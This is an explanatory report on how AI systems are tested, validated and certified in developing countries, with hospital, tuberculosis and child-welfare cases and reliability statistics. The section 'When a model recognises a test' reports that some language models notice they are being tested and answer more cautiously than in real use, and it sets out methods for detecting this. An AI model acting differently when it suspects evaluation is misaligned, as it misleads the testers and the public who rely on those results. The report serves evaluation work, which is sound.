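# Testing AI systems for safety, security and reliability in developing countries

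## What testing, validation and certification mean, and who does them today

Hospitals, welfare offices, farm advisers and other public services across Africa, Latin America and Asia now use artificial intelligence (AI), often in countries where no law specifies how to test it first. Testing means measuring how an AI system behaves. Validation and certification are ways of using those measurements to decide, and to tell others, whether a particular hospital or ministry can rely on the system for a particular job. Universities, civil-society groups and hired auditors already do some of this work in developing countries, but they cover only a small part of the systems in use, and most of their methods come from richer countries with different languages and risks.

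Robot Laura, for example, is an AI system in Brazilian hospitals that estimates the risk that a patient will get worse and alerts staff when the risk is high. It bases the estimate on the patient's last five sets of vital signs over 24 hours, such as oxygen saturation, breathing rate, blood glucose and blood pressure. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics by 2021. The paper's publisher, the Eticas Foundation, is the nonprofit arm of Eticas, an auditing firm that examined Robot Laura for the Inter-American Development Bank and published the results in 2021.

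A hospital director in another city who is considering the system would want to know how many deteriorating patients it misses, and how many false alarms it raises, at the alert setting the hospital would use. The director would also want to know whether the misses fall mostly on one kind of patient, and whether anyone has measured this on patients like the hospital's own. Other questions are what happens when the network fails at night or nobody has had time to take the fifth reading, and who could tamper with the system. The director would also ask who ran the tests, who paid for them, and whether the developer has changed the software since. A health ministry buying for forty hospitals would need to ask these questions for each one, because the answers may differ between hospitals.

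### The basic terms

The *model* in Robot Laura is the trained component that turns vital signs into a risk estimate. The *AI system* is the model together with its data, software, devices, staff and procedures, as used in one place. It includes the nurse who takes the readings and the doctor who answers the alert. It also includes the operating point, which is the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Robot Laura's developer sets this threshold with each hospital's medical team. Two hospitals that run the same model therefore have different systems.

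Most testing effort so far has gone into models. At a July 2025 panel, Boulbaba Ben Amor, director of AI for Good at the Abu Dhabi company Inception, said evaluators need to move quickly to the products people actually use (Digital Watch, *Can we test for trust?*, 2025). *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from a model's capabilities, from deployment risks, which come from the institutions that use it and the people it affects. One of its examples of a deployment risk is a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. On this view, the same model can pass every laboratory evaluation and still do harm elsewhere.

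A *test* is a procedure that measures one stated property of a model or system. Eticas tested Robot Laura when it used 2,874 patient records from a hospital in southern Brazil to calculate how often the system's predictions were wrong for men and for women. *Validation* means showing with evidence that a system does what a stated use in a stated place requires. Somebody therefore has to write down the use and the place, and decide beforehand what result would be good enough. The error rates are evidence towards validating Robot Laura at the southern hospital, but a hospital in the Amazon would have reason to run the test again.

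An *audit* is a structured examination of a specific system against stated criteria, with documented findings. It normally includes several tests and may also cover interviews, paperwork and how staff respond to the system's output. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reserve the word for independent examinations of systems that are in use or close to it, which affects their count of audits, discussed later. Some writers use *assurance* to cover audits, tests and certificates. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defines assurance as assessing and communicating whether an AI system or any of its parts is trustworthy. Most of the 20 practitioners Dias interviewed in Asia, Latin America and Africa said the term is not widely used there. People doing the same work call it "responsible AI", "trust and safety" or "AI compliance", so these terms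 are useful when searching for it.

*Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, or a company's way of managing its work, meets stated requirements within a stated scope and period. A certificate for how a company manages its work gives no assurance about how any particular system behaves. *Accreditation* is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Neither is common for AI in developing countries. Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and reports that a team could follow every recommendation and still not receive a certificate.

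The value of a result depends partly on who produced it. In a *first-party* assessment, the developer examines its own product. A *second-party* assessment comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, such as a buyer, a funder, or an assessor hired by one of the parties. A *third-party* assessment comes from an independent body. Writers do not apply these labels consistently. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the Robot Laura audit second-party in their text and third-party in a table. Second-party seems more accurate, since a development bank commissioned the audit. Dias instead separates internal work by the developer or the organisation using the system, outside work under contract, and work by independent organisations such as universities and civil-society groups. A hospital that tests Robot Laura on its own wards is doing internal assurance in Dias's terms, but a second-party assessment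 in the three-party scheme.

The weakness of first-party testing is that the people who build a model very often also design the benchmarks, the standard test sets used to score it, as Rachel Adams, the head of the Global Center on AI Governance, told the 2025 panel. But independent testers tend to get less access. Eticas had patient records from Robot Laura's developer, but a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, auditing a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, had to work backwards from the published method. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and got no access at all. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think outsiders need less access than these cases suggest, because much of what matters shows up in what happened to the people a system scored. That requires someone to have recorded those outcomes,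 and they complain that hardly anybody does.

### Safety, reliability, robustness and security

"Trust is not a property of machines," Anja Kaspersen of the engineering body IEEE told the panel, and a tester cannot measure it directly. Kaspersen advised breaking it into narrow properties that a tester can check, each with its own methods and lines of accountability. Four of these properties are easy to confuse, but a system can fail on any one while doing well on the others. The safety failure described below comes from the Robot Laura audit, and the other three failures are illustrations.

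*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whatever its cause. Robot Laura, a hospital alert system, had a fairly low overall rate of missed cases, at 5 to 6 percent. When auditors split the records by both age and sex, they found that it most often underestimated the risk for younger women. Their disparity ratio compares the error rate in one group with the rate in a reference group. They accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, but the ratio for missed cases among women aged 18 to 39 was 1.43. They recommended that hospitals warn their staff. The auditors compared predictions with outcomes in past records, so they documented a hazard and not an injury, but a missed alert is how such a system would hurt someone.

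*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs its task correctly over time in ordinary use. For example, an alert might reach the ward within a minute on most nights but take two hours on others, with the same staff, software and equipment. A tester would find this by logging alerts for several weeks, but could easily miss it in a one-day trial.

*Robustness* is how well a system performs when inputs or conditions differ from what is normal or expected. For example, a ward short of nurses may take two sets of readings a day when the model expects five, or a worn blood-pressure cuff may read low. Testers can remove or distort readings and measure how much less accurate the predictions become. The line between robustness and reliability depends on local conditions. Where two sets of readings a day is normal practice, coping with them is a matter of reliability.

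*Security* is resistance to people who deliberately try to misuse the system, corrupt it or extract something from it. For example, someone with a borrowed password could raise a patient's recorded oxygen level so that no alert goes out, or copy the records of everyone on the ward. Worn equipment may produce the same wrong number, but an intruder can look for a weak point and come back to it, so testing with random faults is a poor substitute for a security test.

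Any of these failures becomes a safety failure once it harms a patient, but a system can also be unsafe without any of them. Robot Laura could behave the same way on every shift, with perfect readings and no intruder, and keep underestimating the risk for women in their twenties. Only a test that checks each group of patients for harm would find that problem.

### How many systems, and how many audits

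Nobody knows how many AI systems are in use in developing countries. Latin America is the best-documented region. In a 2024 discussion paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Sebastián Smart recorded 234 algorithms in its public sector, concentrated in social protection, health, education, justice and public security. Galdon Clavell and Magaard use this figure as a lower bound, but it is less certain than that. For most of the 234, there is little public information on which agency runs them, how well they perform, or whether they are still running, so the list surely misses some systems and may well include some that are switched off. No other developing region has a comparable inventory.

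Against this, Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia together. On the strictest definition they put the number at roughly ten to fifteen. These are the cases they name:

| Region | Audits | Other work, which they do not call an audit |
|---|---|---|
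| Latin America | Robot Laura; the Salta pregnancy system; a court-ordered examination of face recognition in Buenos Aires; two Eticas audits that the clients never released | More than a dozen assessments by GobLab, a university laboratory in Chile; a study of a Colombian welfare algorithm from documents alone |
| South Asia | Three academic audits of commercial face and speech services, all in India | An analysis of welfare wage payments in India; Amnesty International's attempt in Telangana |
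| Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, the Caribbean | None | The thirteen assessments with GIZ, which also cover India |

The total depends heavily on what counts as one case. The table has thirteen entries if the GobLab series and the GIZ series count once each, and two of those entries are audits that were never published. If each system counts separately, the two series alone account for more than twenty-five cases. Only six entries are published audits in the authors' own strict sense, and three of those examined commercial services rather than anything a government had deployed.

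The strict definition excludes journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and reviews of a country's general readiness for AI. A count of published work also cannot include the unpublished tests that developers and hospitals run for themselves. The list contains no clinical trials, although an independent trial of a diagnostic tool in use could probably meet the definition. The paper describes no search procedure, so it could easily have missed studies in local journals, such as those in Portuguese or Indonesian.

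Eticas also has an interest here. Its commercial arm sells audits, the paper's main recommendation is that funders require independent evaluation, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper discloses all of this, as well as how much of the record is its authors' own work. The gap still looks real. Even if the paper missed two audits for every one it found, the total for five regions would be about a quarter of the number of algorithms that Smart listed in one region's public sector.

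Most people who do this work professionally are outside developing countries. A 2024 British government study, cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom alone. Several countries have set up government AI safety institutes to test advanced models, but these do not make up for the shortage elsewhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members in the institutes' international network, of which only Kenya and wealthy Singapore are from the Global South, a loose name for the developing regions. The institutes mainly examine whether the most powerful models could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or escape human control, so a ward alert in Brazil or a crop adviser in Ghana is outside their remit.

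### Where the law stands

A country may have an AI law in force, a bill before parliament, or only policies and guidelines. Dias finds that only a few developing countries have adopted or are adopting AI-specific rules, while guidelines on ethics and governance are common. Brazil and Kenya have both tried to pass AI laws, and their experience in 2026 shows how slow that can be.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill would sort AI systems into levels of risk, according to their effect on human life and fundamental rights, with separate rules for each level. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação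 da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and on 5 November it was still in the Chamber (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

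A narrower Brazilian bill on consumer rights would affect testing more directly. It provides for audits to detect algorithmic discrimination and for human review of automated decisions. A congressional committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), but it is not yet law.

Kenya's bill to regulate AI now seems unlikely to become law. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored it to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act, as Nyarangi explained in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (March 2026). The bill would create an AI Commissioner with power to register AI systems, audit them and enforce the rules. It would also create an authority to set standards and run sandboxes, where start-ups try out products under supervision. The commissioner would need specialist qualifications, including a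 master's degree and at least ten years' experience, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026).

In October the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. Its members objected to fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, prison terms of up to two years, and compliance duties that they thought would drive small local developers out of the market. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, finds the worry reasonable because many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups on thin margins, but points out that the gap in the law remains. The government had opened a draft AI policy to public comment in July (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). On 4 December the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy, according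 to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. This is a committee's advice, not a vote of the full Senate, but for now Kenya is among the countries that have policy and no statute. Its Communications Authority does run a regulatory sandbox for AI applications.

Where there is no AI law, AI systems are still subject to older laws, and Dias observes that every developing country has some that apply by default. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people some protection against automated decisions. Brazilian companies had to meet the electoral court's requirements for the 2026 elections while the AI bill was still pending. In Buenos Aires, a judge ruled the city's face-recognition system unconstitutional in 2022, after the examination listed in the table showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were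 not on the fugitive list. A hospital tool such as Robot Laura may fall under data protection, medical device and consumer law. A tester would have to check in each country whether the legal definition of a medical device includes software that only gives advice, and whether a public patient counts as a consumer.

Developing countries differ in much more than their laws. Dias cites estimates of 1,500 to 3,000 languages in Africa and about 1,200 in Southeast Asia; India alone has more than 120, of which 22 are official. China holds about 15 percent of the world's clusters of AI chips, while most developing countries have none suitable for building or testing AI. Priorities also differ, and include fraud and scams in Southeast Asia, and environmental damage and indigenous data in the Pacific islands. Even a term like "fairness" may not mean the same thing in each country. A widely used English-language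 test of bias covers race, religion, disability and six other categories but not caste, so a model could score well on "fairness" in India without being tested for caste discrimination, one of the most common forms of discrimination there.

Orembo notes that Africa's 54 countries differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulatory experience and the capacity of their public bodies, and argues that much AI policy is written on the unstated assumption that a country has working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, steady electricity and a press able to expose failures. Without these, a published test report that could otherwise lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a repair may change nothing.

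## Whether test results from elsewhere hold in a new country

A health ministry that cannot afford its own study of an AI system can often use one done elsewhere, such as a vendor's trial from Barcelona or Seoul or a study published by a neighbouring country. The ministry then has to decide how far to rely on it. The argument for relying on it is that the system passed its test there and local conditions are similar in the ways that matter, so the system will also perform locally.

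When an AI system passes a test, a particular version of the software, at a particular operating point, has reached some pass mark on a particular group of people. A buyer needs to know all of these. Makers of tuberculosis software, for example, release new versions almost every year, so an old result may describe a product that nobody sells any more. The pass mark may also be wrong for the new country. A miss rate that is tolerable where a radiologist rechecks every image may be far too high where nobody does.

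Most of the uncertainty lies in the second premise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates a test's technical adequacy (its rigour and scale) from its contextual validity (how well it fits the places it is meant to inform). A large, rigorous study can still be of little use to a clinic in Malawi. It is hard to know which differences between places matter, but a tester can compare the people, how common the medical condition is, what the predicted variable means, and what staff do with the result.

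### A different population

Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, studied a model that sorts fetal ultrasound images by the body part they show, such as the head, abdomen, thigh bone or chest. Clinicians need the right view to take measurements. The researchers trained the model on images from 1,792 patients at two hospitals in Barcelona, then tested it on images from 1,008 patients in Denmark and 25 patients each in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda.

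They scored the model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen image of, say, a head above a randomly chosen image of something else. Guessing scores 50 percent and perfect ranking scores 100 percent. In Denmark the average AUC passed 95 percent once the model had learned from more than 500 Spanish images. In Algeria it reached 97.9 percent with more than 1,000. Results in the other African countries were lower and less consistent.

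Continent was a poor predictor of where the model would work. The Algerian clinics used a scanner from the same product line as Barcelona's and followed a similar protocol, which probably explains much of the model's good result there. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients.

The researchers then retrained only the last four layers of the Spanish model on images from a few local patients. The AUC rose above 98 percent at all five African sites, and most of the gain came from the first four to six patients. Models trained from scratch on local images alone did worse. In Malawi, for example, such a model reached 93.3 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for the adapted Spanish model. These results are encouraging, but the samples were very small. The researchers used half of each country's 25 patients for training, which left about a dozen for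 testing, and Ghana and Uganda supplied no chest images. A clinic could reasonably adapt a model this way, but it would need many more patients to show that the adapted model was safe.

Buyers of commercial face and speech services usually cannot retrain them, so a drop in accuracy is harder to fix. Three audits of such services by Indian teams adapted the method of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru that compared how well commercial services handled the faces of different groups. One audit tested four face-processing services, and another tested speech recognition for Indian users. The third, *Two-Face* (2021), was an adversarial audit of face recognition, in which the testers tried to make the services fail. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, all three found that services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

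Testers score a speech service against transcripts written by people, and the quality of those transcripts distorted the results of Mishra and Gorana's speech audit. Carelessly labelled local data can make a service look worse than it is, or hide its mistakes.

*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) covers five face recognition systems, three commercial and two open-source, on a set of faces chosen to represent the Global South. Amazon's Rekognition was the most accurate commercial system on average. Among the commercial systems, Face++ varied the most in accuracy in the general results, with a standard deviation of 22.6 percent, but the least on female faces, at 4.14 percent. Consistent accuracy can still be low, so this does not make Face++ a good choice for women. But a ranking of systems on one group may not hold for another.

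### A different frequency of the condition

A system can work equally well on patients in two countries, yet its alerts can be much more likely to be correct in one country than in the other. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Suppose both are 90 percent and the system examines 1,000 people.

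| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 9 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | about 8% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*. In general it equals

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. A vendor could truthfully quote 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity in both places, though a positive result is a coin toss in one and usually wrong in the other.

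Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis shows how much this matters. It gives each image an abnormality score, and people who score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test of their sputum. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it since 2021, in place of a human reader, for people aged 15 and over. *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) compared five commercial products on 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Everyone had an X-ray and an Xpert test, a molecular test of sputum whose result was treated as the correct answer. No company had trained its software on these images. The companies lent their products for free but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

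WHO's target for a triage test is at least 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. With thresholds set to give 90 percent sensitivity, the Indian product qXR reached 74.3 percent specificity and the Dutch product CAD4TB 72.9 percent. The other three products missed the target, with specificity of 61.1 to 67.2 percent.

In the Dhaka study, 15.3 percent of people had tuberculosis. At qXR's sensitivity and specificity, about 39 percent of those it flagged would have the disease. If a programme used the same software in a van in a district where 2 percent of people have tuberculosis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that share would fall to about 7 percent. (The 39 and 7 percent figures are calculated from the study's data, not reported in it.) The programme would need about fifteen sputum tests to find one case, compared with fewer than three at the Dhaka centres.

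That difference is typical. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts prevalence at 10 to 20 percent in triage, where people come to a clinic with symptoms, and below 5 percent in screening, where health workers look for the disease. It adds that screening tends to find the disease at an earlier stage, so the software may not reach the same sensitivity and specificity there, or may need a different threshold to do so. The estimate of 7 percent could therefore be too high.

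### A different meaning of the target variable

A tester can get the people and the frequency right and still measure the wrong thing. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national childhood alert system in South America's Southern Cone. This is one of Eticas's two unreleased audits, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe it without naming the country. An academic centre on another continent had helped develop the model. The system covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Each month it draws up priority lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests an alert for any child in the top 5 percent of estimated risk.

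The model was meant to find children whose rights were at risk. No database records that directly, so the model needed a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for it. The proxy used was entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. The auditors compared five candidate proxies and found that this one was chosen because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to a violation of a child's rights. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore picks out children who resemble the agency's past cases.

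The meaning of a proxy like this also depends on a country's institutions. It measures something different where judges readily order separation and care homes have room than where places are scarce. A foreign test could show that a system predicts separation very accurately, and a ministry would still know nothing about how well it finds children in danger.

The model's headline AUC was 0.94, which describes how well it ranks children across all possible thresholds. The great majority of children show no sign of trouble and are easy to rank low, which raises the AUC, although the rarity of separations alone would not. At its operating point, the system detected 73 percent of the children whom the agency went on to separate and scored the rest as not at risk. A caseworker who heard that the system was "94 percent accurate" might easily disregard a child it had not flagged, and the auditors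 recommended giving staff the detection rate instead.

The audit does not give the share of alerts that are correct, but its figures allow an estimate. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would experience separation (3 in every 1,000), and the system would flag 5,000 (the top 5 percent). If it catches 73 percent of the 300, then 219 of the 5,000 alerts are correct, or about 4 percent. Even if it caught all 300, the share would rise only to 6 percent. These estimates assume that all three of the audit's figures describe the same population.

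A "true case" here is a child whom the agency separates, so some of the other 4,781 flagged children may well be in danger too. The list also contains about fifteen times as many true cases as a random list of the same length. That could justify a caseworker's visit, but not treating an alert as evidence against a family.

The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, out of both training and testing. The system still scored these children every month, although no accuracy figure for the model covers them.

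The auditors also compared predicted risk between groups. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom probably lacked the identity number needed to link their records. It rated indigenous children as higher-risk even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the variables. Children with a relative who had been in the protection agency's care were almost nine times more likely to get a high-risk prediction, and predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. These are differences in predictions rather than errors, and some may reflect real differences in risk. But a system that relies this heavily on poverty and past contact with the agency depends on how one state keeps its records, so the auditors recommended testing whether the model transferred between territories.

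### A different workflow

The same score can lead to different care in two places, because staff, budgets and laboratories differ. With X-ray software, these differences affect the choice of threshold, the score above which a person is sent for a sputum test. In Dhaka, Qin and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 detected 93.0 percent of tuberculosis cases and spared 48.7 percent of people the sputum test, while InferRead DR detected 35.4 percent and spared 90.5 percent. The Stop TB Partnership, which publishes guidance for tuberculosis programmes, warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions of one product, or uses.

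The right setting also depends on how many follow-up sputum tests a programme can afford. A programme in Dhaka that wanted to catch at least 95 percent of tuberculosis cases could have avoided 54 percent of its sputum tests with the best product and 41 percent with the worst. If it could pay for only a quarter of the tests, it would have caught 80.6 percent of cases with the best product and 68.5 percent with the worst. All five products did worse on people over 60 and on people who had had tuberculosis before, perhaps because the software misclassifies old scars as active disease. Accuracy also differed between people who came on their own and people who were referred.

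*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a screening team in Tondo, a district of Manila, used its own routine figures to set the threshold for its TB detection software, CAD4TB. Radiologists had been sending 35 percent of people for sputum tests, and a threshold of 25 out of 100 matched that rate. Within two weeks referrals rose to 37.5 percent, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, after hearing from staff and others involved, the team raised it to 32, and referrals fell below 25 percent. Over about a year the team screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

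In the Dhaka study, which used the same version of CAD4TB, a threshold of about 50 was low enough to catch 90 percent of cases. If the Manila team had used that threshold, it would have referred far fewer people than its radiologists did.

The Manila method is cheap and quick, but it doesn't show how many cases lay below the threshold, because only people above it gave sputum. After the last change, the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9 to 4.2 percent. The higher threshold may have missed cases, or fewer of the people who came may have had tuberculosis.

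### Which evidence to reuse and which to collect locally

Some results do transfer, as those of the Spanish ultrasound model did to Denmark and Algeria, so a country may not need to repeat every test. Tuberculosis software has also performed similarly in different places. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review of public health uses, includes a study of 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, almost none of whom had HIV. Earlier versions of the programs qXR and CAD4TB both had a sensitivity of about 93 percent in that study, with specificities of 75 and 69 percent respectively. In a study of 1,392 people in Lesotho and South Africa, 48 percent of whom had HIV, CAD4TB had a specificity of 68.2 percent at 90 percent sensitivity, compared with 72.9 percent in Dhaka.

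The software's ability to give sick people higher scores than healthy ones carried over between Dhaka and southern Africa, but the threshold may not. To report specificity at 90 percent sensitivity, researchers find the threshold that gives that sensitivity in their own data, so the threshold can differ between studies. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 WHO toolkit for national programmes, notes that accuracy varied substantially between settings even for the same product at the same threshold.

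The toolkit also shows what a local study costs in people. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis (the usual formula is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). The number of people to recruit then depends on how common the disease is:

| Share of people with tuberculosis | People to recruit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 690 |
| 2% | 6,900 |
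| 0.5% | 27,600 |

Each person needs an X-ray and a sputum test. WHO accepts that this may become prohibitively expensive where prevalence is below about 1 percent. A programme with good records can instead pick 138 known cases and 138 people without the disease, or 276 in all. However, people picked this way may not resemble those the programme later screens.

Delay also harms people. Tuberculosis killed almost as many people in 2020 as COVID-19 did, as Qin and colleagues point out, and many clinics have no radiologist. AI products should be compared with the care that patients get while they wait for a better study. In Dhaka, all five products outperformed the three local radiologists who shared the reading, and a clinic with no reader would have more to gain. The case against waiting is strong here because a sputum test follows every alert and can catch a false alarm before treatment starts.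 It is much weaker for the childhood alert system, since no laboratory test can show whether a flagged child is in danger.

Countries can share much of the expense of testing. In June 2025 WHO approved six software products for detecting tuberculosis after a single independent evaluation, which the Geneva foundation FIND began on its own validation platform. This is according to the announcement as republished by EATG, a European HIV patients' group, in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) value such shared evaluations but say they do not replace a short local study of the people a programme routinely screens, or a new check after any substantial update.

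WHO (2024) divides the work similarly in a draft specification for manufacturers. The manufacturer has to show that the software detects the disease, and ministries and programme managers are responsible for finding out whether it is useful in their own health system.

For a hospital or ministry with a foreign report in hand, a reasonable division would be this:

| Evidence | Use of the foreign result | Local work |
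|---|---|---|
| Comparison of several products on the same images | Draw up a shortlist, if the versions match | Check the chosen product on local patients |
| How well scores separate sick people from healthy ones | Rely on it where patients and equipment are similar | A small check, and a fuller one for any group the foreign test left out |
| Groups on which the system did badly | Treat as a warning | Measure the error rates for the same groups |
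| Threshold | A starting point at most | Set it from local data and review it after each update |
| Frequency of the condition | None | Take it from clinic records or a survey |
| Meaning of the target variable | Take the exact definition | Ask local staff what the recorded event means and which cases go unrecorded |
| Effect on patients | A reason to try the system | Follow what happens to people after an alert |

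Several of these local checks are cheap. In the childhood alert system, a few interviews with judges and caseworkers could have revealed the problem with the proxy before anyone ran a statistical test. The prevalence calculation takes a minute once the figures are available. Measuring missed cases costs more because it requires testing people the system did not flag. It deserves the most funding where a missed case can be fatal.

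### When a model recognises a test

Even a local test differs from ordinary use. The ultrasound researchers left out images with visible artefacts, and the products in the Dhaka study scored old images on a server, with no patients waiting. X-ray software should give the same image the same score in a test as in a clinic, but a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, may behave differently when tested. Test questions are often tidier than real ones and more obviously about danger, and some models in use in 2026 write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. If a model answers test questions more cautiously than it would answer a nurse or a farmer, the test makes it look safer than it is. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, because they have the same signs of being a test.

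A tester can check whether the model answers differently in a test than in real use by giving it real questions from the service's logs, with names removed but spelling mistakes kept, and comparing its answers with those from the formal test. The tester can also put the same request to the model twice, worded once like an exam question and once like a message from a patient. If the answers differ, the reply to the patient-style message is the better guide to what the public will get. Matching answers are some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both versions as a test.

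## Reliability in daily use

A tester can measure reliability as the rate at which a system does its task correctly over repeated, ordinary use. This differs from average accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in one pass through a set of test questions. Suppose two chatbots for farmers both answer 90 percent of questions correctly. The first gets the same 10 percent wrong every time, perhaps everything about goat diseases, so a tester can find the weak subject and warn users about it. The second gets any question wrong one time in ten, so a farmer may get good advice one day and bad advice on the same question the next.

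### Consistency across repeats and rewordings

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 18 language models. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. If they answered each of the four questions in a group four times, they would get all 16 answers right an estimated 86 percent of the time on average.

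| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall occurs because even a low error rate compounds over many answers. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2 percent of its answers wrong. If those errors had been random, it would have got 16 in a row right only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because most of its errors were on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Distinguishing the two requires asking each question more than once.

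The percentages don't measure how well a model would do in a clinic, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. However, when they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort (the amount of work a model does before it answers), its score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. Small, fast models, which a ministry with little money may prefer for their lower price, did worst. A tester should therefore use the same model and settings as the service will, and ask each question several times and in several wordings.

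### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures, 300 tests support a claim of "below 1 percent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 percent". One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so "below 1 percent" then takes about 475 tests. Two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*, which takes about 630. The tester should choose the number of tests beforehand, since anyone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad system.

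Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an AI assistant for its clinicians in February 2024. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's quality team later drew 100 cases at random, could assess 99, and found no unsafe outputs. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still have been as high as 3 percent. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean thousands of unsafe outputs annually.

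The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and test questions often are not. A tester may write one question and make thirty from it by changing the name, the crop or the symptom. A model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others, so each extra version adds less information. With *m* versions of each template, *n* questions are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0, every question counts in full. If it is 1, each template counts once, however many versions it has.

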